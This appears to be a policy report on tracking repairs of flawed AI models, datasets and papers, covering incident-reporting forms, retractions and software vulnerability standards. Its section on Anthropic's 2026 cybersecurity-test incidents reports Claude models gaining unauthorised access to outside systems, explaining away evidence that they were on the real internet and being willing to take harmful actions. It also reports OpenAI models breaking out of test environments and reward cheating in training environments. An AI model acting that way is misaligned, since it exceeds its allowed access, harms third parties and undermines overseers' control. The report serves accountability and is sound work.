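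Wu and colleagues tested whether random rewards work without contamination, using a program they wrote to generate long arithmetic expressions. Nobody had published these problems, so Qwen could not have memorised them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems of five or ten steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When they rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

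This comparison has two weaknesses. The new problems differ from MATH-500 not only in being clean but also in testing long arithmetic, which is a different skill from competition mathematics. Wu and colleagues also had to change the reward. An answer such as 6490.42220471333 is almost impossible to match exactly, so they gave partial credit for close answers, whereas rewards for MATH-500 were all or nothing. Neither weakness affects the completion test, which supports the same conclusion.

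Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could bring out a memorised answer. The training method limits how far one update can change the probability of a token, usually to within 20% of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes in either direction roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect, and it pushes the probability back up. Tokens that the model already strongly expects, such as those in a memorised answer, therefore become even more likely.

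Some of the gains came from how researchers tested the original Qwen models. They usually used a chat template, the standard formatting for a conversation, which these models had never learned to use and which lowered their scores considerably. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it could already reach without the template.

Wu and colleagues tested random and incorrect rewards directly, and their evidence against them is strong. They did not repeat the experiments that used a few labelled problems, confidence or self-agreement. Those findings are in doubt because they rest mostly on the same models and benchmarks, but this evidence does not refute them. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards performed well.

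Other researchers can repair this literature by repeating the experiments on new problems and several model families, as Wu and colleagues recommend. A cleaner model from Alibaba would not correct the published results, because they are about Qwen2.5.

### Papers that use withdrawn datasets

Researchers may also keep using data that its makers have withdrawn. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed 946 papers that cited one of three sets of images of people, or something derived from them. Two of the sets had been withdrawn in 2019 after privacy criticism: MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, used for tracking people across several cameras.

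Peng and colleagues examined a 20% sample of the papers they had collected. Sampled papers from 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Multiplying by five suggests about 270 and 365 uses that year. Some of this work may have started before the datasets were withdrawn. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because they did not find every derivative.

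Withdrawal had little effect on access. As with LAION-5B, other people already had copies. MS-Celeb-1M was still on two public archives, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on it. The original DukeMTMC was no longer available, but two derived datasets still contained its images. Most use in 2020 was through derivatives, whose users might never have visited the original website.

Those who did visit would have learned little. Microsoft's page had only filler text, and the company told a journalist that it had removed the data because the research challenge was over. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but did not do so through any official channel for the dataset. A researcher could reasonably have concluded that the links were broken and looked for another copy.

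A later survey, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. Use may well have fallen, but the two studies used different search methods, so the size of any fall is uncertain.

The accuracy figures in a paper based on a withdrawn dataset may still be sound, even though the people pictured didn't consent to the use of their images. Withdrawal can make those figures harder to check, because researchers who want to repeat the experiment should no longer use the data. A note on each affected paper would help, but somebody would have to add it to hundreds of them.

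### Ways to correct a paper

Journals have two main ways to deal with a flawed paper. The journal can publish a correction that states what was wrong and leaves the rest of the paper standing, or it can retract the paper, telling readers not to rely on it at all. Editors can retract a paper even if its authors object. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that Springer Nature retracted a May 2025 paper that had already been cited hundreds of times.

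Researchers post preprints without waiting for review and can upload a corrected version at any time. The official record of the study by Peng and colleagues lists versions from August and November 2021. Readers can still open the first to see what changed, but a citation that gives only the names and the year could refer to either.

Authors who publish their own work can also withdraw it quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on mathematics problems by an internal AI model. It withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Few journals could act so fast, but a preprint's readers depend on its authors being willing to admit a mistake.

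Most leading machine learning research appears at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which lack journals' tools for correcting or removing papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain in a June 2025 position paper that these conferences have no editorial board that can remove an accepted paper and no way to attach a correction. Authors can withdraw a paper but rarely do, and nobody can force them to. ICLR allows public comments, but few people read them and no independent expert checks them.

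| Repair | Who can make it | What happens to the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Journal correction | The journal | It stays up with a linked notice |
| Journal retraction | The journal, even against the authors' wishes | Readers get a warning not to rely on it |
| New preprint version | The authors | It stays available as an earlier version |
| Withdrawal from a conference | The authors, who rarely do it | The authors take it back |
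| Critique published elsewhere | Anyone | It stays as it was, usually with no link |

Critics of a conference paper therefore often publish on blogs or social media. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a blog post arguing that incorrect baselines cast doubt on recent claims about reinforcement learning in language models, an argument close to what Wu and colleagues found about the chat template. Other critics never publish their findings. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because the new method's inventors had tuned the standard one badly, but he didn't write this up because he thought the field would not value it.

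A mistake can then spread from paper to paper. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a formula for how far a model's behaviour shifts when people generate several answers and keep only the best. Others used it to study what goes wrong when training relies too heavily on a reward model. It later turned out that the formula gives only an upper limit on the shift. Schaeffer and colleagues don't know of anyone who has checked whether this changes the results that relied on it.

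They propose that conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Critics would submit papers about earlier work, including their own, and reviewers would judge whether each critique was rigorous, constructive and important enough to publish. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. NeurIPS did something similar when it created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks.

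One objection is that good critiques can already get published. A 2021 paper that questioned years of progress in deep reinforcement learning won an award. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites studies that try to reproduce earlier results, and one conference is just for such studies. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to critiques or connected to the work being criticised, and that smaller venues attract less attention. For example, a critique in the journal *Distill* had about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

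Critics could also use the track for petty or hostile attacks, or be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite researchers who challenged a method for resisting adversarial images, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer's group hopes that strict reviewing and replies from the original authors would limit the damage. But NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025 and already struggles to find qualified reviewers, so the new track would have to compete for them.

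The proposal would make problems much easier to find. It wouldn't give conferences the power to correct or retract anything, so a refuted paper would stay in the proceedings unchanged. A linked critique mitigates the flaw by warning readers who see the link.

### Where retraction notices get lost

Even a formal retraction reaches only some readers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers were still cited a year or more after retraction. OpenAlex, the database he used, marked nearly all of them as retracted, so anyone could have checked. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) reports that the harm is greater in papers that cite a retracted paper indirectly than in those that cite it directly, and that it grows with each further step. An author several steps away has little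 reason to look up the retracted paper.

Language models are also trained on retracted papers. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 of them. In a sample he checked, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. A flawed paper about AI could therefore end up in a later model's training data, much as Larch's wrong doses could through the web.

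It is less clear how much this affects models' answers. Gracia tested five models on official corrections to EU laws, showing each model the original and corrected passages. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage had a date and a label saying which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The label practically gave the answer, but the result shows that the larger models can use this information when they have it.

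He suggests that every document in a training set should link to any official correction or retraction. A public, machine-readable database of retraction notices already exists for papers, so people who build training sets could use it to label or remove retracted papers. Gracia tested labels only in prompts, and it is unknown whether they would help as much in training data.

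## What incident and flaw reports ask about repair

Reports of AI flaws and incidents are often less precise than retraction notices, which identify the paper they apply to. If a report omits which version of a model went wrong, nobody can use it later to check whether that version has a repair.

### Which version went wrong

Before designing their FLARE-AI form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some of these systems belong to developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the others belong to security organisations and public databases. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a website for reporting security flaws, has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems, has 53.

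To repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the 12 systems recorded only the model's name or left the other details to free text.

Suppose a pharmacist reports a wrong dose from "Larch's chatbot" the day after Larch adds its dose filter. Larch's engineers try the same question, get the right answer and close the report. But the pharmacist was using another company's product, which calls the same model without the filter, so that product's users are still at risk.

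The pharmacist may have had no way to find out the version, and Longpre and colleagues note that a flaw in a hosted service may be impossible to reproduce once the provider repairs it.

FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters can give a version, but this may not identify one set of weights. The sample report in the paper gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name OpenAI used for several successive models. FLARE-AI also accepts a session identifier, which a developer can use to find the conversation in its logs.

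FLARE-AI doesn't yet support flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model. Longpre and colleagues leave these to future work. A reporter could list both Larch's reasoning model and the hospital firm's fine-tune as affected, but the form has no standard way to record that the fine-tune inherited the flaw from Larch's model.

### What the European forms ask

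The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for providers of high-risk AI systems and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement and those that serve as safety components of products. Models with systemic risk are roughly the most capable general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for the first group. The Commission published a template for the second group in November 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what those providers must report.

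| | High-risk systems (draft) | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Registration number, system name, model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | The model involved |
| Repair | Remedial actions since the incident, and the provider's first corrective or preventive actions | What the provider has done or intends to do |
| Dates | "Date of incident", with a space for a second date after "to", and the date of detection | Start and end dates, or the best approximations |
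| Updates | Initial, follow-up and final reports, with the expected date of the next one | A report every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that |

The draft high-risk form identifies the artifact better because it has a field for the software version. Both forms accept a general description of the repair, so "we retrained the model" and "we added a filter" would go in the same box, although the first might correct the flaw and the second would only mitigate it. Neither form has a separate entry for the training data, the model that a system was fine-tuned from, or tests of the repair. The high-risk form comes closest to requesting evidence with its questions about whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and whether that assessment is still adequate. A provider could answer yes to both without testing the system again.

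Both forms allow for updates, but the general-purpose template lacks the clear field that act legal would have expected for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. A regulator could therefore mistake an early account of a planned repair for the final result.

### When an incident ends

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission has not defined an incident's end date, which could be the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped or was put right. The current forms don't resolve this, because the high-risk draft doesn't label the second date and the general-purpose rules require an end date without defining it.

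Suppose Larch's chat model causes a patient serious harm on 3 March. Larch adds its dose filter on 5 March, the patient recovers on 10 April, and Larch replaces the model with a corrected version on 1 July. Any of the last three dates could be the end of the incident. Under the rules for general-purpose models, the deadline for the final report depends on when the incident is "resolved", so if they applied to Larch's model, its report could be due on 4 May, 9 June or 30 August.

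Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, which defines the end date as when the systems believed to have contributed returned to normal functioning. The date therefore clearly refers to the systems and not the patient, but a provider could still argue about whether a filter restores normal functioning. The reporter marks the date as known, estimated or unknown. The template has only one end date, even though reporters can list several systems. If the hospital firm's fine-tune had also contributed, and the firm had repaired it in September, the report would have no separate field for that date.

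The draft European guidance is meant to align with the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published 29 criteria for incident reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these put more emphasis than the Commission's form on how people were using a system, how independently it acted, and whether several systems interacted. They also cover failures in the data, the model and the wider system. This would help Larch explain that swapped labels caused its wrong doses, but knowing the cause doesn't show which models still have the flaw.

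Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a field for "remediability". Sidhu and colleagues list it among the measures of an incident's impact, along with frequency, so an answer describes the harm and doesn't show whether the model has been repaired. A patient's death can't be remedied even if Larch corrects its model the same afternoon, and an overcharged customer can get a refund while the model that caused the error stays in use. Sidhu and colleagues also suggest leaving such questions to follow-up reports, because a reporter may not know the answer at first.

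### What the law requires

All these forms matter more when somebody has to fill them in. The table shows the main triggers and deadlines as of December 2026.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
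| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same definition as California's | 72 hours |

The rule in the first row has little practical effect yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among the postponed provisions.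 It doesn't list the duty to report incidents, but that duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect. The Commission also had not published its final guidance on these reports when the Forum wrote in summer 2026.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance. It gives providers two days to report serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If some information is missing, the provider must record that and submit the report anyway.

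California's definition covers four kinds of event. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from loss of control. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded.

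### A defect that has hurt nobody

Suppose Larch's engineers find the swapped columns before any wrong dose reaches a patient. Because the EU's definition requires actual harm, Larch would have nothing to report yet. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* includes incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, so the swapped labels could still cause a reportable incident later.

California's law wouldn't cover the defect either, because Larch's model hasn't used deception to escape its controls. Even if a patient were injured, the case probably wouldn't be reportable there, since the injury wouldn't come from tampering with weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk. For similar reasons, the accidental grading of models' reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI probably wouldn't have been reportable on its own.

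Larch is a small case, but a frontier developer can find many such defects at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a roughly month-long freeze in spring 2026 on changes to the company's reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks its models train on. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It returned the flagged environments to use only after fixing them. The company suspects that defects it failed to remove contributed to incidents it disclosed that summer. By the definitions above, the defects were not reportable when Anthropic found them, though repairing the source then could have prevented the most harm.

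European authorities can act before an incident if they have sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk. Under the amended AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2026), an authority that finds a breach of the rules can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. The operator must then take corrective action on every affected system it has made available on the EU market.

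This comes closer than anything on the incident forms to requiring a separate repair for each artifact, because fixing one of several affected products wouldn't be enough. But it covers only systems that the operator "has made available". An order to Larch could therefore cover all of Larch's own products but not the hospital firm's fine-tune, which would need a separate order. If an operator fails to act, the authority's notice to other countries must include the system's origin and supply chain, which might help them find such derivatives. The authority can act only if it hears about the defect, which Larch has no duty to report as an incident.

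### One incident in two accounts

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, with short entries that an AI system writes from news articles. One entry covers a series of incidents, disclosed by Anthropic in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models should have been in sealed test environments, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet.

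In early September, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* said the incidents had affected three organisations and led to "a temporary halt in AI training", stronger security and organisational changes. The entry had labels for the industry, the types of harm and the kind of victim, but gave no repair status for the models, the test environments or the organisations' systems.

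Its account of the response was also too broad. Anthropic had paused cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning environments, some of them for several weeks, but it had not halted all training. One label gave the system's task as "event/anomaly detection", which is not what the models were doing, so a researcher who counted incidents by these labels would misclassify this one.

Anthropic's own reports have far more information about repair, but it is spread across three documents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the early dates. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It identified three incidents the next day, and on 27 July it notified the organisations and the company that had built the test environments. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three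 organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was working with them on remediation.

A month later, Anthropic described changes to its tests. Test environments now have no internet access by default, and evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. They must also tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and confirm that the task is possible, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the limits. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model exceeds those limits. Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices.

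These measures address the misconfiguration, but sealing the environments doesn't change the models' own tendencies. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It revised this view in a later assessment, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a task.

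The assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 test records but missed a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic found the missed records in August while preparing records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has agreed to investigate the incidents. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

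To see whether newer models had the same tendencies, Anthropic built a simulation of a similar situation:

| What needed repair | Anthropic's account | Status on that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test environments | No internet by default, with a check before each evaluation | Corrected wherever the check confirms that the environment is sealed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time | Unrepaired for partners who use it without cyber safeguards |
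| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% of the time | Mitigated where safeguards run, otherwise unrepaired |
| The affected organisations' systems | All parties notified; no final outcome given | Unknown |

The percentages are uncertain because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its general releases would have blocked the original incidents. But some partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and at the end of August the company was still writing rules for them.

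Anthropic also added tests for these tendencies to its pre-release checks. The tests could keep it from releasing a future model with the same flaw, but they don't change Mythos 5 or show whether the affected organisations have finished their own repairs. Only those organisations can confirm that, and Anthropic has not named them.

Anthropic's revisions are easy to miss because they are split between two documents. The July post has a dated note correcting a small detail, the name of a test in another company's incident. The fourth incident and the new view of the cause are in a separate, later document. Someone who had summarised the July post for a database would not have known the entry was out of date without finding the later document.

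### Who should hear about a shared flaw

Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. The search found problems that Anthropic and its victims had missed, though the two cases had different causes.

Software companies have a more regular procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, who then has time to prepare a repair before the details become public. If the flaw affects several makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and help them agree on timing. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that outside disclosure makes companies release patches much faster.

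This procedure is harder to apply to AI flaws. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may work on many others, and it may work on only some attempts, so developers can disagree about whether a model is affected or fixed. AI researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that involved several developers, and were usually told to fill in a separate form for each one. Eight of the 12 systems surveyed had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the survey found little evidence that developers shared them with competitors. If a researcher contacts only one developer, the others may never hear of the flaw.

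FLARE-AI lets a reporter send one report to many recipients. When the reporter selects a model, the system suggests the model's developer and relevant security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The reports are machine-readable, so each recipient can convert them to its own format. Recipients can also send status updates back to reporters and coordinators.

This works well when a reporter knows which models are affected. A report about Larch's reasoning model would go to Larch but probably not to the hospital firm, unless the reporter knew about the fine-tune. The people who need to know about an inherited flaw are those who can change an affected artifact or stop its use. In Larch's case they include the hospital firm, the hobbyist, the university group and Hugging Face. Larch is the natural organisation to pass on the warning, but it knows only some of them.

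Deciding when to publish a flaw's details is harder with released weights, because people may still be running the old version. If attackers could exploit the flaw, that is a reason to warn known holders of the weights privately first. But Larch should publish a warning about its dosing error at once, even before it has a repair, because secrecy would protect almost nobody and could leave a nurse relying on a wrong answer.

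### The cost of asking for more

The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted feared that long forms would discourage reporting, while developers wanted enough detail to act on. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires little information and shows further questions only when they are relevant. Sidhu and colleagues propose a short first report, with technical detail in follow-ups. That suits information about repair especially well, since few providers will have finished a repair when they first report.

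People also disagree about which events to report. CSET's researchers argue for compulsory reports of all incidents and near misses, and others add that harms that look trivial individually can be serious in total. The objection is that authorities would have to read far more reports, and including every training defect would make this much worse. Anthropic's spring review alone could have produced a report for more than a tenth of its environments, most of which had probably harmed nobody. It would be better to require a report once a defect has reached a released model or dataset, because people outside the company may then need to act on it.

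Confidentiality limits what developers can publish. Anthropic released one lightly edited record of its July incidents but held back the others to protect the organisations involved. Detailed logs can also reveal users' private information, even with names removed. Fear of blame may discourage reports too, which is presumably why the Commission says reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

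A central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports unless the reporter chooses to send them somewhere. Holding child abuse images can be a crime, even as evidence, so FLARE-AI refuses reports that contain them and directs people to the proper authorities. Only one of the 12 systems in the survey gave any guidance on such material.

Most of these objections apply to details of how a flaw works or whom it harmed. They are weaker against a request for the affected version, the type of repair and its date, which take a few words and reveal nothing about patients or victims. But a public list of unrepaired versions could show an attacker which models to try. For exploitable flaws, regulators and the makers of derivatives could receive the full list first, and the public could receive it after those makers have had time to act.

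## A repair record for each artifact

Incident forms record every kind of repair in a single field. Software companies have a better system for security flaws, which lets them publish a separate status for each product. They needed it because most software includes components that somebody else wrote. When a flaw turns up in a popular component, customers ask every supplier whether its products are affected, and the answer is often no. According to the *VEX one page summary* from NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, a product may never load the faulty code, or may have protection elsewhere. NTIA helped start VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), in which suppliers publish these answers in a form that software can read.

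### Four statuses and five reasons

CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency, sets out what a VEX statement must contain. Each statement gives one status for one flaw in one or more products:

- Not affected: the flaw doesn't affect the product, so users need do nothing.
- Affected: users should act, and the supplier must include a statement about what to do.
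- Fixed: the product contains a fix.
- Under investigation: the supplier has not reached a conclusion yet.

A supplier that chooses "not affected" must explain why, either in its own words or with one of five standard reasons. Most of the standard reasons have an equivalent in Larch's case.

| Reason for "not affected" | Equivalent for Larch's dosage error |
|---|---|
| The product doesn't include the faulty component | A model that never trained on the batch or on anything made from it |
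| The product includes the component without the faulty code | A model trained on the dataset after Larch took the batch out |
| The faulty code never runs | A program that uses the reasoning model only to sort letters by department |
| Attackers can't control the faulty code | None, because the error harms people without any attacker |
| Built-in protections prevent every known attack | Possibly the hosted chat model behind its dose filter |

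CISA allows the last reason only if attackers can't get around the protection and users can't turn it off. OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex would not qualify, because OpenAI published a command that removes it. Larch's filter might, since it runs on Larch's own servers. A VEX statement could then list the chat model as "not affected" even though its weights still produce wrong doses. That would mislead anyone who later used the same weights without the filter, so a separate "mitigated" status is safer for AI.

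VEX doesn't require a reason for the status "fixed". This works reasonably well for software, where engineers can often read the patch or check that the faulty code is gone. Nobody can check a model's weights this way, so a claim that a model is fixed needs more evidence than VEX requires.

### What users can do about a flaw

Suppliers can publish VEX statements in several formats. One is the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), from the standards body OASIS. Version 2.0 became an international standard in May 2025, according to OASIS (2025). The draft of the next version, OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), keeps a product's status separate from its remediation, meaning what users can do about the flaw. It has seven categories of remediation:

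| Category | Meaning | Example from Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fix | An official fix from the product's original maker | Reasoning model 1.1, for users of 1.0 |
| Mitigation | Something that reduces the risk but leaves the flaw in place | The dose filter |
| Workaround | A way of setting up or using the product that avoids the flaw | Switching off dose questions in the hospital's software |
| Fix planned | A fix is on its way | A new chat model, due in July |
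| No fix planned | The maker will never provide one | A model that Larch has stopped maintaining |
| None available | No remedy exists at present | The firm's fine-tune, before anyone has worked on it |
| Optional patch | An update for a product that didn't have the flaw | A new version for cautious users of the older, unaffected model |

The draft prohibits contradictory entries. A supplier can list a mitigation and a planned fix for the same product, but can't list a mitigation for a product it has marked as fixed.

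A vendor fix has to come from the original maker, which is a problem for abandoned models. Runway, for example, no longer maintains Stable Diffusion 1.5. If someone else completely repaired its weights, the nearest category would be "mitigation", even though that means the flaw is still there.

The draft also has an "unknown" status for products that nobody is investigating, and warns that their true status might never be determined. "Under investigation" means an answer is due in a later release of the document. The hobbyist's compressed copy belongs under "unknown" unless somebody plans to test it.

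### Which versions have the flaw

A user with an old copy needs to know whether that version is affected. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) describes a format called OSV that lets a program work this out. A record lists the version that introduced a flaw and the version that fixed it, and can repeat the pair if the flaw came back. In one example, a flaw appeared in version 1.0.0, was fixed in 1.0.2, returned in 3.0.0 and was fixed again in 3.2.5. A program that checks version 3.1.0 goes through these events in order and finds that the flaw is present. Larch could record its dosage error the same way if wrong answers from the web brought the error back in a later model.

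If no fix exists yet, a record can give the last version known to have the flaw. Programs then treat every later version as safe, which Chang and Cox warn can be wrong. For example, suppose someone recording the goblin flaw in OpenAI's models had listed GPT-5.4 as the last affected model in March 2026, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. Programs would have treated GPT-5.5 as safe, but it turned out to mention goblins more often.

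OSV also covers flaws that pass from one maker to another. A group that packages Linux with hundreds of other people's programs can publish a record for its own package, with a link to the original, or upstream, flaw. A flaw two steps upstream also counts as upstream. The hospital firm could likewise publish a record for its fine-tune that links to Larch's. OSV's list of recognised software collections includes Python packages, many versions of Linux and add-ons for a code editor. As of January 2026, the list had no entry for AI models or datasets, though anyone can propose one.

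### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A model's flaw is often a matter of how often it gives bad answers, whereas a piece of software usually either contains a faulty line or doesn't. Suppose reasoning model 1.0 gets 400 of 1,000 dose conversions wrong, and version 1.1 gets 3 wrong. If an older model that never saw the batch gets 4 wrong, Larch can reasonably call version 1.1 corrected, because its remaining errors are no more common than they would have been without the batch. Without the older model to compare against, nobody could tell whether the 3 errors were left over from the flaw.

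With three errors in 1,000, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 in 1,000, so "99.7% fixed" would suggest more precision than the test supports. A record can instead give the raw counts and the acceptable error rate, which Larch should choose before running the test.

Version ranges don't work well for hosted models, because a provider can change the weights without changing the model's name. VEX partly solves this problem, because CISA lets suppliers identify a product by a range of dates. Larch could publish one status for its chat model from 1 to 14 June and another from 15 June onwards. But it would have to record every change of weights, including those made for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and outsiders would have to trust the dates.

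Repairs are hardest to track in derivatives. OSV can trace a flaw through the branches of one project's code because the project's history records how each version came from earlier ones. A fine-tune usually has its own page and version numbers, so version 1.0 of the firm's model could come from either version of Larch's. Fewer than a third of Hugging Face models list a base model.

### Lists of ingredients

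A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. The two most widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security group OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that standard lists don't capture what is distinctive about AI systems, such as where their datasets and models came from. Both formats have begun to add fields for AI, and a list that uses those fields is called an AI bill of materials.

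Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how complete these lists would be for existing models. They started with 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool to build a CycloneDX list for each model from its page and files. Every list had the required fields, but AI-specific information, such as limitations and responsible use, was sparse or missing.

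The complete fields cover little more than the model's identity. The study also left out the roughly 97% of models with few or no recent downloads, which their makers probably documented less carefully. A tool that collects published information can't find a parent model that the maker never mentioned.

Erfan and colleagues describe a different approach, AIBoMGen, which produces a signed list while a model is training. The list includes hashes that identify the datasets. This should be far more reliable than reconstructing the list later, but it can't help with the millions of models that already exist.

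Even a perfect list from the firm would only show that its fine-tune came from reasoning model 1.0, but Larch needs a list of everything made from that model. Somebody would have to compile it by collecting other people's lists and searching them for Larch's model. The lists also don't show which ingredients have known flaws. VEX can supply that information, and its designers intended it to work alongside a bill of materials.

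### Withdrawing a dataset properly

For datasets, the closest thing to a repair record comes from Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, who proposed a framework for deprecating datasets in 2022. Deprecating a dataset means telling people to stop using it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) lists what the framework asks for:

- the reasons
- a plan for removing the dataset and limiting any harm this causes
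- a way for people who rely on the dataset to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for access afterwards, usually only for research, legal or historical purposes
- a check at publication, in which authors confirm that they have not used a deprecated version

Microsoft's page for its withdrawn face dataset had only filler text. If Microsoft had followed the framework, visitors would have learned why the data was gone, and researchers submitting papers in 2020 would have had to confirm that they weren't using it. But this check depends on journals and conferences agreeing to require that confirmation, and it doesn't affect papers already published.

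Two later proposals deal with missing and ambiguous records. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that the site hosting a dataset keep a permanent page for it after deprecation that gives the reasons and the original description. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) extends the framework to tests of AI models and recommends giving the version number whenever a benchmark is named. It also suggests assuming that any score reported before a version change came from the old version. A score reported after the change could come from either version, since a tester may keep using the old one for months.

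These proposals would give users much more information about a dataset, but they don't track which models were trained on it or who still has a copy.

### A minimal record

The record below is original to this report, not an existing standard. It uses the flaw, product and status fields from VEX and adds others to fill the gaps described above. The example covers Larch's reasoning model on 1 June and uses invented figures.

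| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Mixes up milligrams and micrograms when converting drug doses |
| Artifact and version or hash | Reasoning model 1.0, with the hash of its weights file |
| Who controls it | Larch controls the official page, and each holder controls their own copy |
| Status | Withdrawn |
| Evidence | 400 of 1,000 conversions wrong, against 4 of 1,000 for an older model without the batch; Larch ran both tests |
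| Date | Tested 20 May, withdrawn 28 May, record updated 1 June |
| Remaining copies | 9,000 downloads; number still in use unknown |
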